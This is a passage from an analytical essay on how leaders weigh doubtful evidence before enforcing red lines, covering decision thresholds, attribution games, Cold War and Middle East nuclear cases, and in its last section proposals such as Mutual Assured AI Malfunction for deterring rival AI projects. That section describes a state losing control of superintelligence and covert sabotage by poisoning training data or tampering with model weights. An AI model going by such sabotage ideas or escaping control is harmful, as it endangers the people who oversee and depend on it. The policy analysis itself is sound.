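At a cost of 1, even odds justify a response unless there is evidence of innocence. When the cost rises by half, from 6 to 9, the evidence must be five times as strong. A leader who put the chance of a crossing at 10 per cent before seeing the evidence would need likelihood ratios nine times as high at every cost.

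### When to wait

Doctors also have to decide whether to act on a doubtful diagnosis, and they can order another test first. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two thresholds. If the probability of disease is below the lower one, the doctor should neither test nor treat, and if it is above the upper one, the doctor should treat at once. The doctor should test only between the two, where the result could change the decision. A National Academies text gives the example of a patient whose probability of disease would be 0.98 after an abnormal exercise test and 0.76 after a normal one. A doctor who would treat at 0.76 would treat after either result, so the test is unnecessary.

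A leader's advisers may disagree about the probability. Before the Abbottabad raid, they gave Obama estimates from 30 or 40 per cent to 95 per cent, and he reportedly complained that the discussion had produced "not more certainty but more confusion". Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a leader choosing between acting now and not acting should treat a range of estimates as equivalent to its average. If estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent are equally credible and rest on the same evidence, the leader should use 69 per cent. People tend to lower such figures out of caution, as Obama may have done. But F already allows for the harm of a mistaken strike, so a leader who also lowers p counts that harm twice.

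The value of waiting depends on how far an estimate might move, which Friedman and Zeckhauser call its responsiveness. They imagine three reports that Obama could have received in April 2011, each putting the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 70 per cent. In the first, analysts have run out of sources, and in a month they are equally likely to say 60, 70 or 80 per cent. In the second, there is a 75 per cent chance that the estimate will rise to 80 per cent, a 20 per cent chance that it will fall to 50 per cent, and a 5 per cent chance of learning that he is not there. In the third, there is a 35 per cent chance of proof that he is there, a 15 per cent chance of proof that he is not, and a 50 per cent chance that the estimate will stay the same.

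The expected estimate a month later is 70 per cent in all three, but the value of waiting differs a great deal. If B is 10, F is 6 and K is 4, the threshold is 0.625. Acting at once is then worth 1.2 on average (7 in benefit, less 1.8 for possible error and 4 for the action itself). A leader who waits can hold back if the new estimate is below the threshold, which makes waiting worth more as long as the opportunity to act remains.

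| What a month may bring | Average value if the opportunity survives | Waiting pays if the chance of losing the opportunity is below |
|---|---|---|
| Little new information | 1.33 | 10 per cent |
| Modest shifts | 2.1 | 43 per cent |
| Possible proof either way | 2.7 | 56 per cent |

If the United States had waited for more evidence, bin Laden might have discovered that Americans were watching him and fled. Similarly, a violator might use a delay after a crossing to disperse its weapons or attack again. The argument for waiting is therefore weak unless investigators have a realistic chance of learning more, for example because they are about to enter the site.

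### When the attacker may be someone else

So far the leader has had only one suspect. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) study a defender with several suspects, and their main application is cyberattacks. In 1998, for instance, American officials traced intrusions into military networks to Abu Dhabi and at first blamed Iraq. They sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

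The model has one defender and any number of potential attackers. In the first stage, chance may give one attacker an opportunity to strike, and that attacker decides whether to take it. Each attacker privately knows how much it would gain from striking, on a scale where suffering retaliation is a loss of 1. In the second stage, the defender receives a signal, which stands for all its evidence about whether an attack took place and who carried it out. A "null" signal means the defender sees nothing out of the ordinary. The defender may get a false alarm, fail to detect a real attack, or blame the wrong attacker.

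The defender then works out the probability that each suspect is guilty, using the signal and how often each suspect tends to attack. Retaliating is worth y against a guilty attacker and y − 1 against an innocent one, so the defender retaliates when the probability of guilt exceeds 1 − y. This is the threshold formula in units where F + B equals 1. An attacker strikes if its gain exceeds the increase in its risk of retaliation. In equilibrium, every player responds as well as it can to the others, and the defender's beliefs match how the attackers behave. Baliga and colleagues prove that the game always has exactly one equilibrium.

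The attackers influence one another without any contact. If one attacks more often, the defender suspects it more and the others less after each alarm, so the others attack more too. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. That choice made sense because North Korea was already a prime suspect.

One of their examples shows how better detection can destroy deterrence. Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia, and retaliates only if it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. In each round, it is equally likely that Israel can attack, that Saudi Arabia can, or that neither can. Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. The rest of Israel's attacks set off an alarm that looks Israeli, while the rest of Saudi Arabia's are split evenly between that alarm and one that looks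 Saudi. In equilibrium, Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes half. There is then a 76 per cent chance that an Israeli-looking alarm came from an Israeli attack, and a Saudi-looking one always comes from a Saudi attack, so Iran retaliates after both.

Iran now improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the attacks it used to miss look Saudi. At the old rates of attack, a Saudi-looking alarm would have only a 38 per cent chance of coming from a Saudi attack, so Iran stops retaliating after such alarms. Saudi Arabia then attacks whenever it can, which makes it a more likely source of Israeli-looking alarms too. Iran's confidence that Israel is responsible for those alarms drops to about 62 per cent, so Iran stops retaliating altogether, and Israel also attacks whenever it can. The chance of an attack in each round rises from 43 to 67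 per cent, even though Iran detects a larger share of attacks.

Deterrence can also suffer with a single suspect, if the defender learns to look for conclusive proof. In another example, an alarm that points to North Korea is three times as likely after a real attack as without one. American analysts then learn to detect a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and they can find it in a quarter of its attacks. Because some alarms from real attacks would include the code, an alarm without it is now only twice as likely after a real attack as without one. The United States retaliates less often after alarms without the code, and North Korea's rate of attack rises from 25 per cent to 33. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) reports a similar result from a different model, in which deceivers sometimes benefit from highly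 accurate detectors.

Baliga and colleagues show that fewer false alarms always strengthen deterrence, and so does better detection, as long as identification gets no worse. A defender also does better if it can commit in advance to a retaliation policy. In one case, the best policy is to retaliate more often after strong signals but never after ambiguous ones. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga and colleagues recommend responding aggressively when the information is good and accepting that some attacks will go unanswered.

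The model makes the strong assumptions that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is, that everyone calculates probabilities correctly, and that nobody hits back after retaliation. The examples prove that better detection can backfire but do not show how often it does. Most importantly for red lines, the model assumes that the defender would want to retaliate if it knew who was guilty. In the terms used above, B is always larger than K, so the model leaves out the leader who would not retaliate however strong the evidence.

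### Proof for other people

A leader who wants to enforce a public red line often needs support from allies, legislators and voters, who may see only part of the evidence. Suppose everyone starts at even odds that the line was crossed. Published blood tests have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of a crossing, and a secret intercepted call, independent of the tests, has a ratio of 6. The leader, who knows about both, puts the chance of a crossing at 90 per cent, while the public, who know only about the tests, put it at 60 per cent.

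The leader can say that secret evidence exists, but how much this helps depends on trust. If people think the government would certainly make such a claim after a real crossing, and would make it half the time even without one, the claim should only double the odds they give to a crossing. The war in Iraq gave people reason for such suspicion. *Justifying the War in Iraq*, an essay on the Bush administration's public statements, argues that the available evidence did not warrant the administration's confident claims. It lists shifting the burden of proof and claiming to have convincing evidence that could not be revealed among the administration's methods.

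Survey experiments suggest that voters respond to degrees of certainty. Jardine, Porter and Shandler (2024), in *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, asked 2,025 Americans how to respond to imaginary cyberattacks. In a typical question, described in Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024), intelligence agencies might be 70 per cent certain that China was behind one attack and 40 per cent certain that Britain was behind another. Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but the effect also depended on which country was suspected and on the respondent's political party. *Responding to uncertainty* found that the timing of attribution matters too, so a government that spends months strengthening its case may also change how much people want to retaliate. However, real governments seldom give the public a percentage, and people may react differently to an actual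 attack.

A leader who needs every ally to agree faces a further hurdle. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) models such decisions by combining games of incomplete information with voting rules. As a simple illustration, suppose three allies judge the evidence independently, and each would vote to act after 80 per cent of real crossings and 20 per cent of false ones. If a majority is enough, the alliance responds to about 90 per cent of real crossings and 10 per cent of false ones. Requiring unanimity reduces responses to false crossings to under 1 per cent, but also reduces responses to real ones to 51 per cent. Allies usually share intelligence, so their errors will overlap and the gap between the two rules will be smaller.

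A leader who is already convinced may therefore have a good reason to keep gathering proof. If the leader is 90 per cent sure, B is 10, F is 6 and the burden of acting alone is 9, the threshold is 0.94 and the leader should hold back. If allies and a legislature would share the risks and reduce the burden to 6, the threshold falls to 0.75 and the leader should act. More evidence could justify acting by winning their support, even if it left the leader no more certain. Obama could order the Abbottabad raid on fifty-fifty odds partly because it was secret, so he did not have to win a public argument about the evidence first.

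## Was doubtful evidence the cause of inaction or an excuse for it?

Doubt about the evidence caused a leader's inaction if the leader would have acted on conclusive proof. Otherwise it was an excuse, even if the doubt was reasonable. Nobody can observe what a leader would have done, so historians have to infer it from how governments behaved and what their officials wrote.

### Four tests

The most direct test is whether a government acts when the evidence improves, as it should if it was waiting for proof. If it does not, something else was probably holding it back, although the downsides of acting may also have grown in the meantime.

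A rising standard of proof is another clue that doubt may be an excuse. Officials who ask for corroboration, receive it and then ask for something harder to obtain may never be satisfied. But a stricter standard is reasonable when new evidence exposes a weakness that nobody had noticed.

Governments that want to know whether the other side has crossed a line usually look for evidence, so leaving obvious questions unasked suggests that a government would rather not know. Setting up an inquiry is only weak evidence that a government wants to know, because whoever sets it up chooses the question.

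Historians can also compare private records with public statements. If a president told voters that the facts were unclear but wrote in his diary that he knew them, doubt probably did not hold him back. However, archives open slowly and selectively, and a diary entry may record a hunch that the president would never have acted on.

None of these tests fully separates doubt about the evidence from the burden of responding, because a more burdensome response calls for a higher probability of a crossing. Suppose a leader is 85 per cent sure that the line was crossed but would need to be 95 per cent sure to order such a burdensome response. The doubt is a real obstacle, but it would not matter if the response were less burdensome.

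### The flash of 22 September 1979

Vela 6911 was an American satellite that monitored the Earth for nuclear explosions from an altitude of about 110,000 kilometres. Early on 22 September 1979, its two light sensors, called bhangmeters, recorded a double flash somewhere in a region that included the southern tip of Africa and parts of the South Atlantic, Indian Ocean and Antarctica. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its shock front briefly turns opaque and hides the fireball, then clears. The National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006), a collection of declassified reports, notes that Vela satellites had recorded 41 such flashes before, all confirmed by later data as nuclear explosions.

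A state that carried out such a test faced an implied threat of consequences, although President Jimmy Carter had not issued an ultimatum. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and both main suspects, South Africa and Israel, had joined it. In 1977, after satellites found an apparent test site in the Kalahari Desert, South Africa had also assured Carter that it had no nuclear explosives. Under the Glenn amendment, passed the same year, a state other than the five recognised nuclear powers stood to lose American aid if it set off a nuclear device.

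Officials at first assumed that somebody had tested a bomb. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) includes the findings of three scientists who reviewed the signal for the CIA in October and judged it consistent with a nuclear explosion. One of them, the physicist Richard Garwin, wrote that he would bet two to one on a test. On 23 October Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on nuclear proliferation, reported that the intelligence agencies had high confidence in a small atmospheric explosion. But nobody knew who was responsible. Smith told a congressional committee that there was no evidence against either Israel or South Africa.

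A finding against either Israel or South Africa would have caused Carter political or diplomatic harm. He had brokered a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel six months earlier, and Burr and Cohen think that sanctions against Israel would have been a political catastrophe for him. If South Africa had been blamed, African governments would have demanded broader sanctions, which could have disrupted the negotiations over Rhodesia and Namibia as well as American talks with South Africa about its nuclear programme.

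After news of the flash leaked to the press, Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, appointed eight outside scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to examine the technical evidence and consider whether a natural event or a false alarm could explain the signal. The panel focused on the two bhangmeters. One was more sensitive than the other, so their readings had differed in a consistent way during earlier explosions. This time the readings followed that pattern during the first pulse of light but not the second, which suggested a source close to the satellite. In May 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". It suggested that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

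Many government scientists disagreed. Analysts at the Los Alamos and Sandia weapons laboratories thought the signal fitted a nuclear explosion. SRI International, a research contractor, calculated that two meteoroids would produce such a signal about once in a billion years. The Defense Intelligence Agency put the chance that a single meteoroid had caused it at less than one in a hundred billion. These tiny figures can mislead because they are evidence against meteoroids, but not against every harmless explanation. The panel believed the Vela satellites had recorded about a hundred other unexplained signals, and this might have been one more. To compare a harmless cause with a nuclear test, analysts also had to consider how likely a test was to disturb the sensors in this way and leave no detectable fallout.

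*The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident* (Wright and De Geer, 2017) re-examines the signal. Wright and De Geer note that the sensors' readings also drifted apart during a confirmed French test in 1974, although later in the flash. The panel had compared the 1979 signal with 12 earlier explosions, but had cut off those records where such drift normally begins. Solar panels covered most of the satellite, so much of the debris from a collision would have flown away from the sensors. In a companion paper with the same title, De Geer and Wright (2018) use radioactive iodine and underwater sound to support the case for a small nuclear test. The thyroids of Australian sheep slaughtered in November 1979 contained iodine-131, a product of nuclear fission. The US Naval Research Laboratory had traced the sound to waters near the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of South Africa. Its report is still secret,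 and nobody has produced conclusive evidence about who carried out a test.

### Did Carter's government want to know?

The search for evidence was serious. The Air Force mounted one of its largest air-sampling operations in years, and the CIA sent people to the region to collect leaves that might hold fallout. The National Security Agency searched its intercepted communications and found nothing. But aircraft did not go to collect fallout for several days. Cohen and Burr's *Revisiting the 1979 VELA Mystery* describes a 2019 conference at which John Deutch, a former under secretary of energy, called that delay "chillingly bad".

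Officials showed less curiosity about Israel. In 1977 Carter had told his staff to stop pressing Israel about its past nuclear dealings with South Africa. In early 1980 an Israeli missile engineer visiting MIT apparently hinted to Ruina that the flash was a joint Israeli and South African test. Ruina passed this on to Washington, where two officials decided the story was not worth pursuing.

The administration's private and public records do not match well. On 27 February 1980 Carter wrote in his diary of "a growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had tested a bomb near South Africa. The National Security Archive's *Controversy Hovers over Possible Nuclear Signal Detected in South Atlantic in 1979* (2019) cites a White House memorandum from a month earlier, which recorded that the CIA put the probability of a test at "90% plus". The administration nevertheless made the panel's view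 its semi-official position. When newspapers reported the DIA's criticisms that summer, the White House released a lightly censored version of the panel's report.

A document that mentions a nuclear test doesn't necessarily show that officials believed one had happened. The Director of Central Intelligence's *The 22 September 1979 Event* (December 1979) examined which country might have been responsible, but it assumed, at the National Security Council's request, that the event was a nuclear explosion.

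People still disagree about whether politics influenced the panel. A senior DIA official called its report a "whitewash". An analyst from the Livermore weapons laboratory recalled Ruina telling him in 1985 that his job had been to look for any explanation other than a nuclear explosion. Richard Muller, the youngest member of the panel, replied that Ruina's remark did not represent the others and that people who knew them would laugh at the idea of political pressure. By his account, the members unanimously believed at their first briefings that there had been a test, and changed their minds as they studied the data. Garwin also changed his mind.

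John Despres, then the CIA's national intelligence officer for proliferation, thought nobody needed to pressure the panel. He said the standard of proof for action was far higher than the intelligence could meet, and that this was "generally convenient, both politically and diplomatically". A State Department options paper written less than three weeks after the flash had suggested that even a 15 to 30 per cent chance of a malfunction would make a big difference.

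The doubt was real, especially about who was responsible. If Carter accepted the CIA's 90 per cent probability that there had been a test, and thought any test had a 70 per cent chance of being Israel's, he would have been only 63 per cent sure that Israel had conducted one. But proof would have forced him into a confrontation he wanted to avoid, so he was probably not sorry to lack it. The evidence does not show that he would have imposed sanctions if he had been certain.

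### Certifying that Pakistan had no bomb

In the 1980s Pakistan was the main route for American weapons to rebels fighting the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and it was also building a nuclear bomb. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* reports that in the summer of 1981 State Department analysts estimated that Pakistan could probably already make a workable device, although its enrichment plant at Kahuta had not yet produced enough material. The Los Angeles Times' *‘83 Memo Warned of Pakistan Nuclear Effort* (1992) describes a later memo showing that the department knew of an active weapons project by 1983.

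Washington drew two red lines for Pakistan. The first was a letter in September 1984, in which President Ronald Reagan warned Pakistan's ruler, General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent. The second was the Pressler amendment, which Reagan signed into law on 8 August 1985. Pakistan could receive American aid only if the president certified each year that the country did not "possess a nuclear explosive device" and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its possessing one. Dawn's *The correct narrative on Pressler* describes the first condition as factual and the second as a matter of judgement, and argues that the wording favoured continued aid.

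A state could make weapons-grade uranium, test detonators and keep the parts of a bomb in separate buildings, and its ally could still maintain that the state did not "possess" a device. Officials often discussed this dispute over what counted as possession as if it were about missing facts. In March 1987 Zia told *Time* magazine that Pakistan could build a bomb whenever it wished. Even this did not contradict the certification that Pakistan did not possess a device, because he had not said that Pakistan had built one.

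Reagan certified Pakistan every year from 1985 to 1988, and George H. W. Bush did so in 1989. *Pakistani Atom Weapon Reported Near*, a 1986 newspaper article in the CIA's files, reported that Reagan had certified Pakistan the week before, although intelligence his administration considered reliable showed dramatic progress towards a weapon. An official said the certification should not imply approval of the nuclear programme.

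The line on enrichment was no better enforced. *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985* (Burr, 2015) documents an argument within the US government over whether to enforce such limits at all. An official at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency suspected that the State Department had influenced the outcome of a Pakistani man's trial for nuclear smuggling to avoid upsetting relations with Pakistan. By July 1987 the agency's director, Kenneth Adelman, believed that Pakistan was already violating the enrichment line. He warned that a failure to respond would further damage "presidential credibility", according to the University of Maryland's Digital Archive.

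That month American agents had arrested Arshad Pervez, a Canadian born in Pakistan, for trying to buy special steel for Pakistan's centrifuges. Adelman wanted to cut off aid under the Solarz amendment, which penalised states that smuggled American goods for nuclear weapons. Adelman (1987) recorded in *Certification on Pakistan*, a memorandum to the president, that George Shultz, the secretary of state, recommended in November that Reagan "now certify" that Pakistan had no device. Reagan did so in December. In January 1988 he accepted that the smuggling fell under the Solarz amendment and waived the penalty at the same time. Because the law allowed this waiver, he did not need to dispute the evidence to avoid imposing the penalty.

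The private record is the strongest sign that doubt was an excuse. The Wilson Center reports that officials feared hearing the "truth" from Pakistan about its nuclear work, because it would have made certification impossible. A government that wanted to resolve its doubts would have welcomed such an admission. But the officials had some reason to think the legal question was difficult. Reagan warned Congress in 1988 that, as evidence accumulated, presidents might be unable to make the required judgement with any certainty.

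Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to certify Pakistan, which blocked delivery of 28 F-16 fighters Pakistan had ordered, according to the Congressional Record (1995). The timing suggests that Washington enforced its line once it needed Pakistan less. But Pakistan's program had apparently also advanced by then, reportedly by shaping enriched uranium into bomb cores, so the evidence and the strategic consequences of acting changed at nearly the same time. The earlier waiver and the fear of hearing the truth are therefore better evidence that doubt was an excuse than the date of the cut-off is.

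### A reactor in the Syrian desert

In April 2007 Meir Dagan, the head of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, brought Washington photographs of a large building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. American satellites had photographed the outside, but analysts had not known what the building was for. The new pictures showed the inside during construction, and the equipment closely resembled that of the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, which had produced plutonium for bombs.

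Six months earlier, President George W. Bush had responded to North Korea's first nuclear test by warning that the United States would treat any transfer of nuclear weapons or material by North Korea as a grave threat and hold the North fully accountable. Building a reactor for Syria came close to crossing that line, though lawyers could have argued about whether a reactor without fuel counted as "material".

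In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), George W. Bush recalls the CIA director, Michael Hayden, telling him that analysts had high confidence that a building in Syria housed a nuclear reactor. They had only low confidence that Syria had a nuclear weapons programme, because they could not find the other plants it would need to turn plutonium into a weapon. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked Bush to bomb the site. Bush replied that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies said it was a weapons programme. He proposed to expose the reactor publicly and demand that Syria dismantle it, keeping force in reserve. Olmert told him this was very disturbing.

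American officials told reporters in April 2008 that they believed the Syrian reactor was meant to produce plutonium for weapons, since it did not look suited to generating electricity or to research. They had only low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme because they had little physical evidence of the remaining steps in building a weapon. That rating did not mean a programme was unlikely, so it did not by itself give Bush a reason to hold back.

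Bush gave Olmert the same reason in a private call that he later gave readers of his memoir. This is some evidence that he meant it, although the account of the call also comes from the memoir. But he also considered secretly sending a team to blow up the reactor, and dropped the idea after the CIA and the military judged it too risky. Doubt about a weapons programme had apparently not ruled out a covert attack. He also asked for more proof than his own warning required. The warning was about what North Korea had transferred, and a transfer could be forbidden whether or not Syria had a complete weapons programme.

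Bush's advisers also had worries unrelated to the evidence. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, and Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, opposed a strike in part because they feared a wider war while about 160,000 American troops were in Iraq. The vice-president, Dick Cheney, argued for an American attack. He writes in *In My Time* (2011) that when Bush asked whether anyone else agreed with him, nobody raised a hand.

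Israeli aircraft destroyed the building on the night of 5 September 2007. Israel's evidence of a weapons programme was not much better than Bush's, but a Syrian bomb would have threatened Israel far more directly than the United States. Israel also expected the reactor to start operating soon, after which an attack might spread radioactive material along the Euphrates. If it had waited for evidence of a weapons programme, it could have lost its chance to act. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared.

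Because Israel acted first, nobody can tell whether stronger evidence would have persuaded Bush to act. Doubt probably influenced him more than it had influenced Reagan over Pakistan, but the risk of another war was reason enough to refuse.

### Why a government hides what it knows

After the raid, the Syrian, Israeli and American governments all kept quiet about the reactor. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had violated its airspace but denied that it had lost a nuclear plant. The United States waited more than seven months to publish its evidence, and Israel did not officially admit the strike until 2018. Israeli and American officials thought that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, would be less likely to retaliate if nobody humiliated him in public.

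The political scientist Austin Carson has found similar behaviour in earlier wars. Soviet pilots secretly flew against American aircraft during the Korean War. American leaders knew about it and helped keep it secret because they feared that an angry public would demand a wider war. Carson argues that rivals can tacitly cooperate to hide an act when both want to limit the fighting. A government in this position may claim ignorance even when it has excellent evidence.

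Carson and Allison Carnegie applied the same reasoning to broken international rules in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), which challenges the common view that publicity helps to enforce rules. A state that learns of a neighbour's secret nuclear programme may start one of its own, so exposing one violation can encourage others. A government trying to uphold the rule may therefore conceal the violation or deal with it privately. Carnegie and Carson support the argument with a formal model and declassified records of American policy on nuclear proliferation.

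Their theory suggests a less cynical explanation of Washington's silence about Pakistan. Burr notes that American officials worried about a preventive Indian strike on Pakistan's nuclear sites. If Washington had announced that Pakistan had a bomb, India might have attacked or expanded its own programme. But the aid to Afghan rebels already gave Washington a reason to keep quiet, and it is hard to tell how much the fear of India contributed to its silence.

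Announcing a crossing and not punishing it can also be worse than saying nothing. In October 1979 Smith wrote that failing to respond to the Vela flash could make it harder to stop proliferation in Pakistan and India. If Carter was not going to impose sanctions, an inconclusive finding at least spared him from admitting that a country had tested a bomb and gone unpunished.

In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Carnegie and Carson examine a different reason for secrecy, which is that a government may want to expose a violation but fear revealing a spy or an intercepted communication. They find that governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA after it became better at protecting secrets. A government that is privately certain but publicly vague is therefore not always looking for an excuse. A government protecting its sources should be willing to share the evidence through a secure channel,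 while one trying to avoid acting would have little reason to.

### Iraq and the case for caution

Doubtful evidence did not stop the United States and its allies from invading Iraq in March 2003. The American intelligence estimate of October 2002 stated with high confidence that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. UN inspectors returned that November and carried out hundreds of inspections. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said he needed months to resolve the remaining questions. The invasion began less than two weeks later.

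President Bush's administration treated the lack of findings mainly as a sign that Saddam Hussein was hiding his weapons. The tests that reveal an excuse for inaction can also reveal one for action, and in this case the push for war continued while the evidence for it weakened. In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that the intelligence agencies were "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons.

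Anyone who had lived through the intelligence failure over Iraq had good reason to distrust the words "high confidence". Defenders of Bush's caution over al-Kibar and of President Barack Obama's over Syria argue that both men had learned a necessary lesson from it. After Iraq, analysts took more care to separate what they had observed from what they inferred, as when Hayden gave Bush two confidence levels. A strict standard of proof also protected other countries from attack over weapons they might not have. If leaders lower their standard whenever critics accuse them of making excuses, they will eventually repeat the mistake made over Iraq.

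There is also evidence that Obama's officials meant what they said. On the White House call of 25 April 2013, an official said the administration had chosen to send the senators an unclassified reply and had finished its assessment within a day of receiving their letter. Telling the public that Syria had probably used sarin made inaction harder to defend, and a government that only wanted to avoid the subject could have replied in secret.

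This defence is strongest for the spring of 2013, when the physical evidence had real gaps, and weaker for the decision after Ghouta, when Obama called the case powerful. It is also incomplete, because leaders learned from the Iraq war both that intelligence could be wrong and that a short intervention could become a long and costly war. A leader moved by the second lesson would hesitate even with perfect evidence. Officials who cited Iraq as a reason for caution could sincerely have had both lessons in mind, so the comparison alone does not show which one mattered more.

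### Comparing the cases

The table below compares these decisions with the later ones on Syria and Iran. It lists the downsides of acting as leaders seem to have seen them at the time. For Vela and Pakistan, acting meant sanctions or an end to aid rather than an attack.

| Case | Evidence at the time | Expected cost of acting | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vela, 1979 | Agencies leaned strongly towards a test; culprit unknown | High: Middle East peace and talks in southern Africa | None |
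| Pakistan, 1985–89 | Strong on a weapons programme; disputed on possession | High: supplies for Afghan rebels | Aid continued |
| Iraq, 2003 | High confidence, but inspectors found little | Underestimated | Invasion |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 (United States) | Reactor nearly certain; little evidence of other weapons work | High: wider war | Diplomacy proposed |
| Al-Kibar, 2007 (Israel) | Much the same | Lower if the raid stayed secret | Air strike |
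| Ghouta, 2013 | High confidence in the attack and the culprit | High: a longer war | Disarmament deal |
| Khan Shaykhun, 2017 | Washington confident; no international finding yet | Low: a single strike | Missile strike |
| Douma, 2018 | Chlorine likely; sarin uncertain | Moderate: Russian forces nearby | Missile strikes |
| Iran, June 2025 | Uranium well measured; no known order to build a bomb | Reduced by Israel's campaign | Air strikes |

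The quality of the evidence does not predict the response very well. Washington had stronger evidence after Ghouta than it had against Iraq in 2003, yet it attacked only Iraq. The expected downsides of acting match the responses in the table better, but anyone filling in that column already knows what each government did and can easily infer from inaction that a government thought the downsides too great. Leaders also exaggerate the dangers of a policy they have rejected and understate those of one they have chosen.

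The cases are not independent, since Iraq shaped several of the later decisions. They are also not a representative sample, because historians study the cases that became controversial. The cases can prove that governments sometimes fail to act on strong evidence and sometimes act without it, but they cannot show how often doubt is the main reason for inaction.

Al-Kibar offers the clearest comparison, because Israel and the United States assessed the same building in the same months with much the same intelligence. Their different choices must have come largely from different stakes, risks of acting, or standards of proof. But this does not show that Bush's doubts were insincere, since Israel stood to lose far more than the United States did from wrongly judging the building harmless.

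Cases in which doubt prevented a mistake are easy to overlook. In 1998 American analysts suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear facility under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. The Clinton administration negotiated access instead of attacking, and in May 1999 American inspectors found a large complex of empty tunnels there.

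## What would trigger a threat against an AI project, and could a rival see it?

Large data centres pose much the same problem as the tunnels at Kumchang-ri. They are easy to find from above, but a photograph of the roof shows very little about what the computers inside are doing, which a state would need to know if it threatened to sabotage a rival's AI project for going too far.

### Deterrence by sabotage

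The best-known proposal for such a threat is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), set out in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares to strike first. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before he became Meta's chief AI officer.

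Their argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that built it might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or might keep control and dominate everyone else. Its rivals would be in danger either way, so they would rather disable the project before it succeeded. The argument is mainly about the United States and China, each threatening the other's projects while its own are under threat.

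A worried government would begin with espionage. It might then turn to covert sabotage, using hackers or blackmailed insiders to tamper with the training data or the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The finished system would perform worse than its makers expected, and they might never learn why. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges. If covert methods failed, the government could openly attack a data centre's cooling system or the power station that supplies it. After that would come missiles, which Hendrycks and colleagues think would probably be unnecessary, and finally threats to things unrelated to AI. They want governments to make this escalation ladder clear to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war.

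They are less specific about what would lead a government to start escalating. Their targets are "destabilizing" projects and bids for dominance, and they write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival "believes it poses an unacceptable risk". The rival's belief is enough, so nobody has to establish that a line was crossed. This is closer to a general warning than to a red line, since a state cannot tell what it must avoid. They seem aware of the gap. They list defining escalation thresholds and watching rival projects among the problems that have no tidy technical solution, and they want governments to spare data centres that only run services for consumers.

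### A line at intelligence recursion

Hendrycks gave a more definite example of a red line in a post on X, quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to stop the development of AI more capable than humans.) His example was an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without human help. He thought a recursion would probably take months, and that rivals could notice and disrupt it.

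Hendrycks and colleagues define a recursion as fully autonomous AI research and development, unlike today's research, in which AI assists people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, all working around the clock. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take one year. The state that achieved this might gain a lasting lead, or it might lose control of the AI it had developed.

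This line's clear strength is that it is not arbitrary in Altman and Miller's sense, because research without people differs from research with them. But the word "fully" is open to dispute. If a laboratory had AI systems propose, run and interpret every experiment while a human director approved the list each Monday, a rival would call this a recursion. The laboratory could reply that a person is in charge, and it could easily keep such a person in place. Better spying would not end this dispute, because it would be about classification, like the argument over whether Pakistan "possessed" a bomb.

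The MAIM paper mentions other possible lines. According to MIRI, its appendix also counts sophisticated cyberattack and expert-level virology as critical capabilities. The paper calls for an international agreement against publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist, but that limit is meant to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and would not stop a rival power from building one.

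### The objection that automation is gradual

David Abecassis, who made MIRI's case against MAIM in April 2025, thinks the proposal's main weakness is that it lacks a clear line outsiders can monitor. AI systems already help researchers, and he expects that help to grow smoothly with each new model, so no single improvement would look like the moment the line was crossed. He compares this gradual progress to salami slicing over Ukraine and Taiwan.

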